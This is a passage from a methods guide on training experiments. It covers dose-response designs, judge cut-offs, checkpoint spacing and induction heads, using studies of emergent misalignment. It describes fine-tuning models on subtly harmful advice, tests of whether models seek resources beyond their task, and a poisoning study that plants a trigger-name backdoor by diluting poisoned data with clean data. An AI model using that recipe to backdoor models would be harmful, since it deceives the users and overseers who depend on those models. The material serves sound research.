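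Arms can still be compared partway through a schedule, as *ZEMA* (2026) explains for two optimizers. Both arms follow a cosine schedule planned for 3.2 billion tokens, so comparing them at 0.4 billion tokens is fair, but neither score is what a run planned for 0.4 billion would have reached. In the invented experiment, the 4-point gap at step 200 is a valid estimate for those half-trained models, but the gap between finished 200-step runs could be larger or smaller.

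### Three ways to vary the dose

A team can test earlier checkpoints of one run, train separate runs of different lengths, or vary the treated share of the data while keeping the number of steps fixed. The table gives the compute needed for four doses with three seeds, including controls, when a full run takes 400 steps.

| Design | What changes besides the amount of treatment | Runs | Total steps |
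|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | Total training, repetition, learning rate | 6 | 2,400 |
| Separate runs of 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps | Total training, and repetition unless the data are new | 24 | 6,000 |
| Four treated shares, plus 0% | The amount of untreated data | 15 | 6,000 |

Testing earlier checkpoints takes the least compute and shows when the effect grew. Separate runs are better for choosing how long to train, because each one completes its learning-rate schedule. They need a control arm at every length because general drift also depends on length. Branching the cooldowns from shared runs would reduce the training they require to 3,120 steps.

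With separate lengths, the team must also choose between repeating examples and adding new ones. *EvoLM* tried both when fine-tuning a model with 1 billion weights on mathematics. One set of runs made 1 to 32 passes through 100,000 examples, and another made a single pass through 50,000 to 400,000 examples. With more passes, mathematics scores rose until about eight passes, while scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four passes and then fell. With more distinct examples, mathematics scores kept rising and the other scores fluctuated. Four passes through 100,000 examples and one pass through 400,000 take the same number of steps, so "more fine-tuning" is too vague a description of the dose. (Token budgets for midtraining raise the same question at a larger scale.)

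Varying the treatment's share of the training data is the best way to separate the treatment from the amount of training. Every run has the same length and schedule, and a single 0% arm serves as the control for all the others. If the team assigns shares to runs at random, a trend across shares is experimental evidence. Lowering the learning rate can also weaken a treatment, but it weakens everything else the model learns too.

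### Varying the share of harmful advice

Kaplan used this design to test how well a set of questions detects changes in a model's behaviour. Each model trained for two passes on the same 6,000 medical questions with answers, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied. Each larger share included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. The reference model trained only on correct answers.

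The main test measured whether a model would turn down resources, access or influence beyond what its task required. It used 30 questions in six wordings each, and another model classified the replies. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers relative to the 0% model. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, but Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase.

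| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, the effect grows steadily with the dose. Steps, questions and learning rate are the same in every run, so they can't explain the trend. With reasoning on, the same weights seem to have a threshold between 75% and 90%. A team that tested only with reasoning on could conclude that the model resists harmful data until there is a great deal of it. The shape of a dose-response curve can depend on how the model is tested, even when training is identical.

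Kaplan also checked how small a change the test could detect. Each model answered everything twice, and the 95% interval for the difference between its two sets of answers excluded zero in only 2 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce. With reasoning on, the test would usually detect a change of about 3 points, so low sensitivity alone doesn't explain the flat stretch up to 75%. With reasoning off, it could reliably detect only changes of 8 points or more at the 25% dose, where the measured change was 4.7.

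The weak point is that most doses had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation among questions, not among runs. The three repeated runs, at 75% and 100%, agreed with the originals within those intervals. That is reassuring for a trend of more than 40 points, but less so for the differences between neighbouring doses.

### When less treated data has a larger effect

More treated data does not always produce a larger effect, even when the number of steps is fixed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where harmful or odd training data had almost no effect until they diluted it with ordinary data.

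In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users named Michael. The resulting lists, which they call poisoned examples, contained no German words. The clean examples were lists the same model wrote, without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the lists and asked them everyday questions. The table gives the share of German answers when the user was called Michael.

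| Training data | Steps | German answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | about 400 | 0% |
| The same 5,000, repeated for longer | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned examples | 7,820 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples | 8,210 | 72% |

Adding clean data also lengthened training, so the extra steps could have caused the rise from 0% to 72%. In the second row, training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone had no effect, which rules out that explanation. Clarke and colleagues ran this check only for the largest mixture.

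They also kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned data, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and returned to 0% when all of it was. In a second set of runs, with newly generated data and a slightly different training setting, the rate was 36.7% at the 30% share and peaked at the 35% share. The rise and fall is well supported, but the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

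A team that compared only 0% with 100% poisoned data would find no effect. But if the amount of clean data stays the same, the effect grows with the number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, the rate was 0% for 400 poisoned examples, 18% for 500, 33% for 650, 70% for 1,500 and 72% for 5,000. Raising the poisoned share of a fixed total also reduces the amount of clean data, and in this experiment the effect required both poisoned and clean data.

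The lists are unusual because the trait never appears in the training text. An experiment with bird names has no such hidden signal. The poisoned examples gave a user called Michael obsolete names from an 1838 book, and the clean ones gave James or Alice current names. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions like a 19th-century person 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. When the total was 5,000 examples, the rate was again highest for intermediate shares of poisoned examples and was below 5% at both ends. A language model judged these answers, and the researchers found it lenient, though that can hardly account for a difference of more than 60 percentage points.

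Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), and either could account for the trait. The task is a much larger feature than a single name, so it can fit the data with a smaller coefficient and therefore a smaller penalty. The trait then becomes tied to making lists and doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples have the same task without the trait, which makes the name the better explanation.

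With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

The value q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c give the strength of the penalty on the task and the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With q = 1 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones added. If the total number of examples is fixed, a larger poisoned share reduces the c/n_p term but increases the other term, so L is highest at an intermediate share.

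The formula fits the shape of the results better than the details. With q = 1 and a total of 30,000, it puts the peak at about 50% poisoned data, whereas the experiments peaked at 30–35%. A lower q would move the peak down, but the clean and poisoned lists in this experiment were very similar. The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the German habit without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. The researchers call the formula a simplified hypothesis.

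Two other results support the general idea. Removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested, as did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions. Kaplan's harmful and correct answers had no such marker to tell them apart, which may be why the effect there grew with the share of harmful answers.

Hill's caution about irregular curves applies here, because the rise and fall needs a more complicated explanation than "more poison, more effect". The comparisons with matched steps still give strong evidence that the data mixture caused the German answers. A team that varies the treated share should include intermediate values and also vary the number of treated examples while holding the untreated data fixed.

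### Using training loss instead of steps

If steps are a poor measure of dose, a team could instead measure how much the model has learned from the treated data, using a metric such as its loss on that data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow harmful datasets, such as risky financial advice, and compared this loss with the models' answers to unrelated questions. In most cases, broad misalignment increased as the loss fell.

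They then tested whether the learning-rate schedule affected alignment at a given loss. They trained one model on the financial advice with cosine schedules, some with restarts, and with cyclic schedules, in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. Their Max Score Difference is the largest alignment advantage among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

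With 24 questions about harmful behaviour, the largest difference in alignment scores was 14.4 points. With 320 questions, it was 1.5, so most of the apparent advantage came from the small test. The correlation between loss and alignment score on the larger set was 0.84, so runs with lower loss were usually less aligned. On 200 general questions, the correlation was weaker, at 0.51. For this model and dataset, the loss reached was a useful guide to misalignment across schedules. Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA fine-tuning, and a different kind of schedule might not follow the same pattern.

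Loss has drawbacks as a measure of dose. In some runs it dropped quickly and then levelled off, after which it barely differed between checkpoints. It can also fall because the model memorises repeated examples. And treated and control runs train on different documents, so the same loss doesn't mean that they have learned the same amount. A team could measure both arms' loss on one shared set of texts, but the method may change how fast that loss falls. Matching checkpoints by loss would then remove part of the effect the team wants to measure. The main comparison between arms should therefore use equal steps, with loss as a second axis for runs that received the same data.

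## Is an abrupt change in the model or in the measurement?

Some scores stay flat for most of a training run and then jump between two checkpoints. The model may have changed that quickly, but a score that depends on a cut-off can also jump while the model changes steadily. An unintended difference in the training data can also produce a real jump that has little to do with the method.

### How a steady change becomes a jump

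All-or-nothing marking can create a jump in scores. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Per-token accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

One more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 1.3 points to whole-answer accuracy when per-token accuracy is near 0.80, and about 6.3 points when it is near 0.95. At 0.50, the model gets a whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test, as if it had learned nothing.

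A cut-off on a judge's score has a similar effect. In most work on emergent misalignment, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and researchers count answers below 30 as misaligned. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share below a cut-off c is:

share = Φ((c − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a standard deviation of 15 and a cut-off of 30, the results are:

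| Mean judge score | 60 | 45 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers below 30 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

The mean falls by 15 points each time, but the share rises by 14 percentage points and then by 34. If the standard deviation were 5, the share would rise from 0.1% to 50% in the last step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, a single score with no spread. The score changes smoothly, but the thresholded result jumps from 0 to 1.

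The cut-off can also distort a comparison between arms. Suppose the mean score falls from 60 to 45 in the control runs and from 45 to 30 in the treated runs. The gap in mean scores is 15 points at both checkpoints, but the gap in misalignment rates grows from 14 to 34 percentage points. A team that looked only at the rates might conclude that the method's effect had suddenly become stronger.

How much the cut-off distorts the result depends on how the scores are distributed. If the judge gives nearly every answer either about 90 or about 10, the mean and the share below 30 move together, and the cut-off distorts very little. A team can check this by plotting all the scores at the checkpoints on either side of the jump.

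### The dispute over emergent abilities

This problem became well known through a debate about model size. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, that were absent from smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

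Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abrupt jumps can come from the choice of metric, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as models got larger, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that would need correcting. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking. Schaeffer and colleagues also made new "emergent" abilities appear in image networks by choosing strict metrics.

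They compared finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints, but the arithmetic is the same whether p rises with size or with training.

Jason Wei, who had helped to define emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about the strict metric. He gave the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23, where 37 is closer to the right answer than −2.591 but neither is useful. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be valuable if it could predict when the strict one would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

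Another reply is that some jumps remain on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports such jumps across pretraining checkpoints. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps. The score Schaeffer and colleagues used divides the total change by the typical change between neighbouring models. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step jumps from 20% to 90%.

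A team with checkpoints can use the strict metric to see when users would notice a change, and the continuous metric to check whether the model had been moving towards it for some time.

### Apparently instant realignment

Alignment research has the same problem with cut-offs. *An Emergent Mirage* starts from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, but the artefact it reports was in the training data.

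They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on financial advice in three phases. Some runs trained on bad, then good, then bad advice, and others on good, then bad, then good. The data had 6,000 pairs of answers, each with one risky and one safe answer. They used two versions of LoRA, one with a single very small adapter and one with larger adapters throughout the model. Each phase lasted about 700 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every five steps.

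The misalignment test consisted of eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude nonsense.

Initially, training on bad advice produced a spike in misalignment, and switching to good advice brought the rate down within five steps, or 40 examples. The model then stayed mostly aligned even when the researchers trained it on bad advice again.

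The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths and kept the content the same, a realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They also report that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, though the paper gives less detail on this than on the return of misalignment.

The same cut-offs gave different results when the answer lengths changed, so a cut-off alone can't explain this result. Length affected what the model learned, perhaps because longer answers taught it a more cautious style or gave it more tokens of safe text in each step. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

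The researchers also looked for signs of an abrupt change inside the model. Earlier work had reported a spike in the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, and a sharp turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. If vₜ is the adapter's weights at step t, the turn is:

turn(t) = cosine of the angle between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have reversed direction. Both measures spiked near step 200, but the spikes didn't match the misalignment rate. The direction measure rose and fell throughout all three phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

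Internal signals may still be useful. Nghiem and colleagues built monitors that track activations instead of sharp turns in the weights. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, which covered four models with three seeds each, the monitors raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where misalignment passed 6%.

### How far the result can be trusted

*An Emergent Mirage* shows most convincingly that answer length can create a misleading pattern across checkpoints. Its evidence about emergent misalignment in general is much weaker, because the study used one base model and mostly one dataset, and it reports no repeated seeds or error bars. It doesn't overturn the five-seed comparison of secure and insecure code by Betley and colleagues.

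Eight questions is also a small sample. If every answer to one question became misaligned, the overall misalignment rate would rise by 12.5 percentage points, which could look like a broad change in the model.

The same eight questions can miss changes too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared them with a 3,202-item test of eight specific behaviours. Across 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on the eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change in behaviour, so it was a reasonable guide to overall misalignment. But after training on insecure code, the rate averaged zero across the eight base models, even though discrimination had risen by 18% of the gap between its original rate and 100%.

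The timing in *An Emergent Mirage* is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the researchers scored every 25th checkpoint, which would be one every 125 steps, yet they also report a drop in misalignment after only five steps. The paper may also mix its two LoRA set-ups when it compares internal signals with behaviour, since it compares a spike from the single adapter with misalignment rates from the larger ones. The graphs of behaviour show only the share of misaligned answers, although the judge returned full scores.

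### Keeping the full scores

A team should report the mean judge score beside the share of scores below the cut-off. If both change sharply between the same two checkpoints, the cut-off is probably not the cause of the abrupt change. If only the share jumps, the team should try other cut-offs, which it can do without rerunning the judge if it has saved every score.

Domingues and colleagues get a more finely graded score from each judgement by averaging all possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, instead of taking the single number the judge writes. This works only if the judge's vocabulary has a single token for a number such as 85. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns of a judge that splits numbers into digits, for which this method would reduce every score to its first digit.

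The coherence filter keeps nonsense from counting as misaligned, but it can also lower the misalignment rate when the model stops making sense. Suppose 80 of 400 answers are misaligned at one checkpoint and all 400 are coherent, for a rate of 20%. At the next checkpoint, half the answers are incoherent, including 70 that would have been misaligned. Only 10 of the remaining 200 are misaligned, so the rate drops to 5%, which looks like sudden realignment. The team should therefore plot the share of answers the filter excludes at every checkpoint.

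### Matching length and format

Treated and control examples should have the same prompts and similar answer lengths, and they should use lists, code and refusals equally often. Domingues and colleagues had controls with matching prompts for 12 of their 13 datasets. Matching prompts alone wouldn't have prevented the problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, where the safe and risky answers were already paired.

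If a team can't match the lengths exactly, it can add an arm trained on long answers with the control content. A jump in that arm would suggest that length caused it. Cutting long answers short is a poor solution because the model may learn to stop mid-sentence.

Changing the format of the test questions partway through a series of checkpoints could also create a jump in the results. In a talk for FAR.AI, *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans explains that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when questions resembled the format of the training data. A team that tests two formats needs to use both at every checkpoint and plot them separately.

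### Using one judge throughout

Suppose a team scores its early checkpoints in March and its later ones in June, and the company that runs the judge updates it in between. If the new version scores more harshly, misalignment will seem to jump in every run at the first checkpoint scored in June. Comparing the arms at each step removes this error only if the update shifts both arms' scores by the same amount.

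A fixed model name doesn't guarantee a fixed judge, because the version behind the name may change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports using one dated version of GPT-4o, with one set of prompts for alignment and coherence, in all its main evaluations. The safest approach is to save every answer, then score them all with one version of the judge, in random order and with the arm and step hidden.

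Judges can agree closely on scores and still disagree about how many answers are misaligned. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares two newer judges with GPT-4o. Both judges' alignment scores correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.95. But Cohen's kappa for whether an answer was misaligned was 0.90 for GPT-5.6-luna and 0.76 for Gemini-3.8-flash, which classed fewer answers as misaligned.

The researchers decided in advance to adopt GPT-5.6-luna as the main judge only if its scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with GPT-4o's and every difference in the first batch of experiments kept the same sign in all seeds. That is a good test of whether conclusions hold under a different judge, but a team would still need to rescore the old checkpoints with the new judge before putting old and new checkpoints on one graph.

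The judge's instructions vary between studies as well. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same cut-offs as *An Emergent Mirage*, 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence, but its judge is told to return only a number. The judge in *An Emergent Mirage* can also label an answer as code or a refusal, and is told emphatically not to miss any harmful case. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses a cut-off of 30 for both alignment and coherence. Because of these differences, rates from the three studies can't be joined into a single trajectory.

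Even a fixed judge makes mistakes, so people should check a sample of its verdicts. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), they labelled 320 answers without knowing which experimental condition each came from. The judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. If those rates hold at every checkpoint and r is the true share of misaligned answers, the measured share is:

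measured share = 0.851r + 0.011(1 − r) = 0.011 + 0.84r

A true gap of 20 points between the arms would then appear as 16.8 points. Constant errors like these make a jump smaller but don't create one. A false jump can appear when the errors change during training, for example if the model adopts a style that the judge misreads. The sample should therefore include answers from both arms and from both sides of the jump.

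Reading answers can also show that the judge is counting the wrong thing. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small model on benign datasets and found emergent misalignment under the usual scoring method. After reading the answers, they concluded that the method overestimated emergent misalignment by including kinds of response that didn't fit the definition.

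### Testing more checkpoints around the jump

Wide spacing between checkpoints can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the share of misaligned answers is 2% at step 100 and 50% at step 125. If the team has saved a checkpoint every five steps, it can score the four in between. The table shows what the team would find if the mean score fell steadily from 60 to 30, again with a standard deviation of 15.

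| Step | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean judge score | 60 | 54 | 48 | 42 | 36 | 30 |
| Share below 30 (%) | 2 | 5 | 12 | 21 | 34 | 50 |

At this spacing, the change is gradual, but it would still be abrupt relative to a run of 2,000 steps, because it takes up little more than 1% of training. Wei similarly argues that even if performance would look smooth with enough intermediate model sizes, the rise can't be predicted from the long flat stretch before it.

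If no checkpoints exist between steps 100 and 125, the team can resume from the full checkpoint at step 100, using the same data in the same order, and save every step. It should do the same for the control run with the same seed, and look at each run separately before averaging, because averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. For example, if three runs jump from 0% to 60% at steps 100, 150 and 200 respectively, their average rises to 20%, then 40%, then 60%.

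## Would the same abrupt change have happened without the method?

Suppose a treated run changes abruptly between steps 400 and 450, and the team has ruled out the judge, the cut-off and the spacing of checkpoints as the reason. The model did change, but models also change abruptly in ordinary training, so the method may not have caused the jump.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change happens early in pretraining and involves in-context learning, which is a model's ability to adapt to the text it is given without any change to its weights. A language model predicts words late in a text better than words near the start because it has more preceding text to use.

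Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked in-context learning in 34 models by measuring how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 and stayed there. For a large model, that window is 1–2% of training.

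Induction heads formed in the same window. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head continues a repeated pattern by making token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. This normally takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, and the induction head uses those records to find the token that followed A.

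On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models with the new heads became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. But they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving the models a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A model can't have memorised such a sequence, so it can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved abruptly either.

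A team that introduced a new kind of training document at 2 billion tokens would have seen in-context learning more than double soon afterwards. It might have credited the documents, even though the same rise would have happened without them. Olsson and colleagues found the rise in every model with at least two layers, and small models trained on a different dataset also showed it. It didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate.

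### Other milestones in ordinary training

Induction heads are one of several regular developments. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints with simple statistics of the training text. Early on, the models' predictions mostly followed how common each word is. They then came to follow how often a word appears after the previous word, and later after longer sequences.

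The order was the same in models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on two training datasets, and in three architectures: Mamba, RWKV and the transformer, which most language models use. In the 18 models that the researchers trained themselves, the probabilities the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, even between architectures. These shifts are more gradual than the formation of induction heads, but a team that looked only at runs using its method could still mistake one for an effect of that method.

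Models trained with the same method can reach a milestone at different times. Baherwani and colleagues studied the same Pythia runs as van der Wal and colleagues, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model received a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it had to supply. All ten runs learned this at both 160 and 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

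The probability of the right token stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so a cut-off didn't create these jumps. But the checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the change could have taken several hundred steps. The jump also came at different times for different prompts for the same task within the same run.

The runs of a given size differ only in their seed, so if one treated run reaches a milestone before one control run, that could easily be chance. (Comparing the timing properly takes several runs per arm and a way to handle runs that never reach the milestone.)

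### Batch size, context length and repetition

Ordinary training settings also affect when induction heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the batch size (sequences per training step) and the context length (tokens per sequence). They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on 1 billion tokens and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

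For every model, they scored how strongly its best head attended to the right token on a repeated random sequence. They fitted three straight segments to this score over training, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The formation point is the bend where the rise begins. With U as the formation point in steps, B as the batch size and C as the context length, their formula is:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

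Larger batches and longer contexts therefore make the formation point come earlier when time is counted in steps. Model size made no detectable difference once the formula included batch size and context length. Across the 35 models used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed formation points, measured in tokens. On models left out of the fitting, the formula accounted for 77% to 93% of the variance in formation points.

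Most settings had only one run, but Aoyama and colleagues trained six combinations of batch size and context length with three seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was at most about 16% of the number of steps, which is small compared with the effect of the settings. The exact exponents are less certain, because the exponent for batch size averaged 0.47 instead of 0.37 when the researchers refitted the formula to those six combinations alone. The formula may also fail for very long contexts. In some runs, a longer context seemed to delay formation, possibly because the model has more tokens to search through.

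Repetition in the data had a different effect. The researchers selected passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping batch size and context length fixed. With more repetition, the heads' scores rose faster and ended higher. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

Repetition did not significantly change the point at which the rise began (p = 0.12), but the correlation was −0.64, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Even if the rise always starts at the same step, repetition can change how fast the score rises, and so when it reaches a level that a team has set as a milestone. Suppose a head's score starts to rise from zero at step 2,000. It reaches 0.4 at step 4,000 if it gains 0.2 per 1,000 steps, but not until step 6,000 if it gains 0.1.

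A training method can accidentally change the context length or the amount of repetition in the training data. A team may increase the context length to fit long documents. Writing documents from one template may add repeated phrases, and filtering out repetitive pages may remove them. Each of these changes could shift when induction heads form, whatever the documents are meant to teach.

### Steps or tokens?

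The effect of batch size and context length reverses when a graph shows tokens instead of steps. Each step processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens at the formation point is:

N = U × B × C = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The exponents are now positive, so larger batches and longer contexts delay formation. The table gives the formula's predictions for three settings.

| Batch size | Context length | Steps to formation | Tokens to formation |
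|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 1,680 | 110 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 64 | 2,048 | 1,090 | 143 million |

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, probably because averaging over more text gives a more reliable gradient. But each step uses twice as many tokens, so total tokens rise by 55%. Whatever the exact exponents, this reversal happens whenever doubling the batch size or context length saves some steps but fewer than half.

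Suppose the team doubles the context length only in the treated arm, to fit its new long documents. The treated runs then form induction heads 35% earlier when measured in steps but 30% later when measured in tokens. If the team looked only at steps, it might report that long documents speed up in-context learning. Neither figure is evidence about the effect of the documents' content, because the formula predicts both from the context length alone.

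If both arms have the same batch size and context length, steps and tokens differ only by a constant factor, so the same arm is earlier on either axis. If the treated arm needs a different setting, the team should add a control arm that uses that setting with the ordinary documents. Tokens are usually the better axis for questions about compute, which depends more closely on tokens than on steps. Steps are more useful for checking whether a jump coincides with a change in the learning rate.

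An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows how much the axis can matter. They trained models with 160 million weights on synthetic data before ordinary text to test whether this made abilities appear sooner. The synthetic data included nested brackets and sequences from cellular automata, which are grids of coloured cells that change according to fixed rules. The control models trained on ordinary text from the start. The experiment used four seeds.

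Both kinds of synthetic data made the models continue repeated patterns earlier, even when Baherwani and colleagues counted the synthetic tokens as part of the treated models' training. The ordinary text came to 10 billion tokens, or about 2 million per step, so the 164 million tokens of cellular-automata data equaled only about 80 ordinary steps.

But those 164 million tokens came in small batches that took 5,000 steps, as many as all the training on ordinary text. If those steps are counted, the abrupt change came no earlier in the models trained on cellular automata. Counting steps makes the method look worse than it is, because a step with a small batch takes much less computing. Counting tokens is a fairer measure of computing, but the several thousand extra updates could still have helped in some way unrelated to the structure of the data.

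The same synthetic data didn't consistently help models learn another ability, continuing a numbered list, any sooner. Baherwani and colleagues warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions when the timing varies this much.

### Testing whether a milestone belongs to the method

In a hypothetical result of the experiment on admitting uncertainty, all three treated runs jump from about 24% to 37% near step 400. The team believes that passages in which characters admit a mistake caused the change. The table lists five ways to test this.

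| Test | Result that counts against the method |
|---|---|
| Look at the same curve in control runs | The control runs jump near step 400 too |
| Train another arm on an equal amount of neutral data | That arm jumps in the same way |
| Start the treated documents 200 steps later | The jump stays near step 400 |
| Remove the passages in which characters admit a mistake | The jump still happens |
| Copy the changed part of the model into an earlier checkpoint | The answers don't change, or the same part of a control run works just as well |

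The control runs should come first, because they may show whether the method caused the jump. If they jump near the same step as the runs with the method, the method didn't cause the jump, though it may have made it larger. If they jump at step 700, the method may have sped up a change that would have happened anyway. If they haven't jumped by step 1,000, they may still jump later, and the team would need longer runs to find out.

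### Neutral data

Ordinary control runs aren't enough if the method adds training. Suppose the treated runs train on special documents for 200 steps before the rest of fine-tuning, and the control runs skip this stage. When both arms reach step 400 of the shared stage, the treated models will have had 200 more updates. A placebo arm, also called an active control, trains on neutral documents for those 200 steps instead. The neutral documents should match the special ones in length, format and repetition.

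The experiment with synthetic data has no arm of this kind. Baherwani and colleagues could have added one by training some models on the same symbols in random order. If those models also continued repeated patterns early, the rules behind the brackets and automata would not explain it. The bracket and automaton data partly serve as controls for each other, but both have structure that could help models continue repeated patterns.

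### Changing the proposed cause

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at the same time as the jump in in-context learning, but the timing alone couldn't show which caused the other, or whether a third change caused both. So they made induction heads easier to form and checked whether in-context learning changed too.

Each token has a key, a list of numbers that a head uses to judge how relevant the token is. In an ordinary model, a head in the first layer can't tell from a token's key which token came before it, so induction needs a second layer. The altered architecture mixes each key with the key of the previous token:

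new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key of token j, and s is a proportion between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. This change lets a single layer form induction heads. With it, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and appeared earlier than usual in models with two or more layers. If in-context learning had still appeared at the usual time when induction heads formed earlier, induction heads could not have been its main cause.

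The experiment with altered keys is better evidence than the coincidence in time, but the alteration might have helped other mechanisms too. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as weak evidence for large models, where altering the keys made less difference.

A team can test whether a training method caused a jump by changing when the treatment starts. If a jump appears at step 400 when treated documents are introduced at step 0, introducing them at step 200 should move the jump nearer to step 600. A jump that stays at step 400 probably has another cause, such as a scheduled change in the learning rate. The shift may not be exactly 200 steps, because the model will have learned other things by then and the learning rate will be lower. Testing several starting points is therefore more informative than making a single change.

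### Removing the proposed cause

A team can remove a suspected component from a finished model or prevent it from developing. Olsson and colleagues took the first approach. When they switched off induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such results for their largest models.

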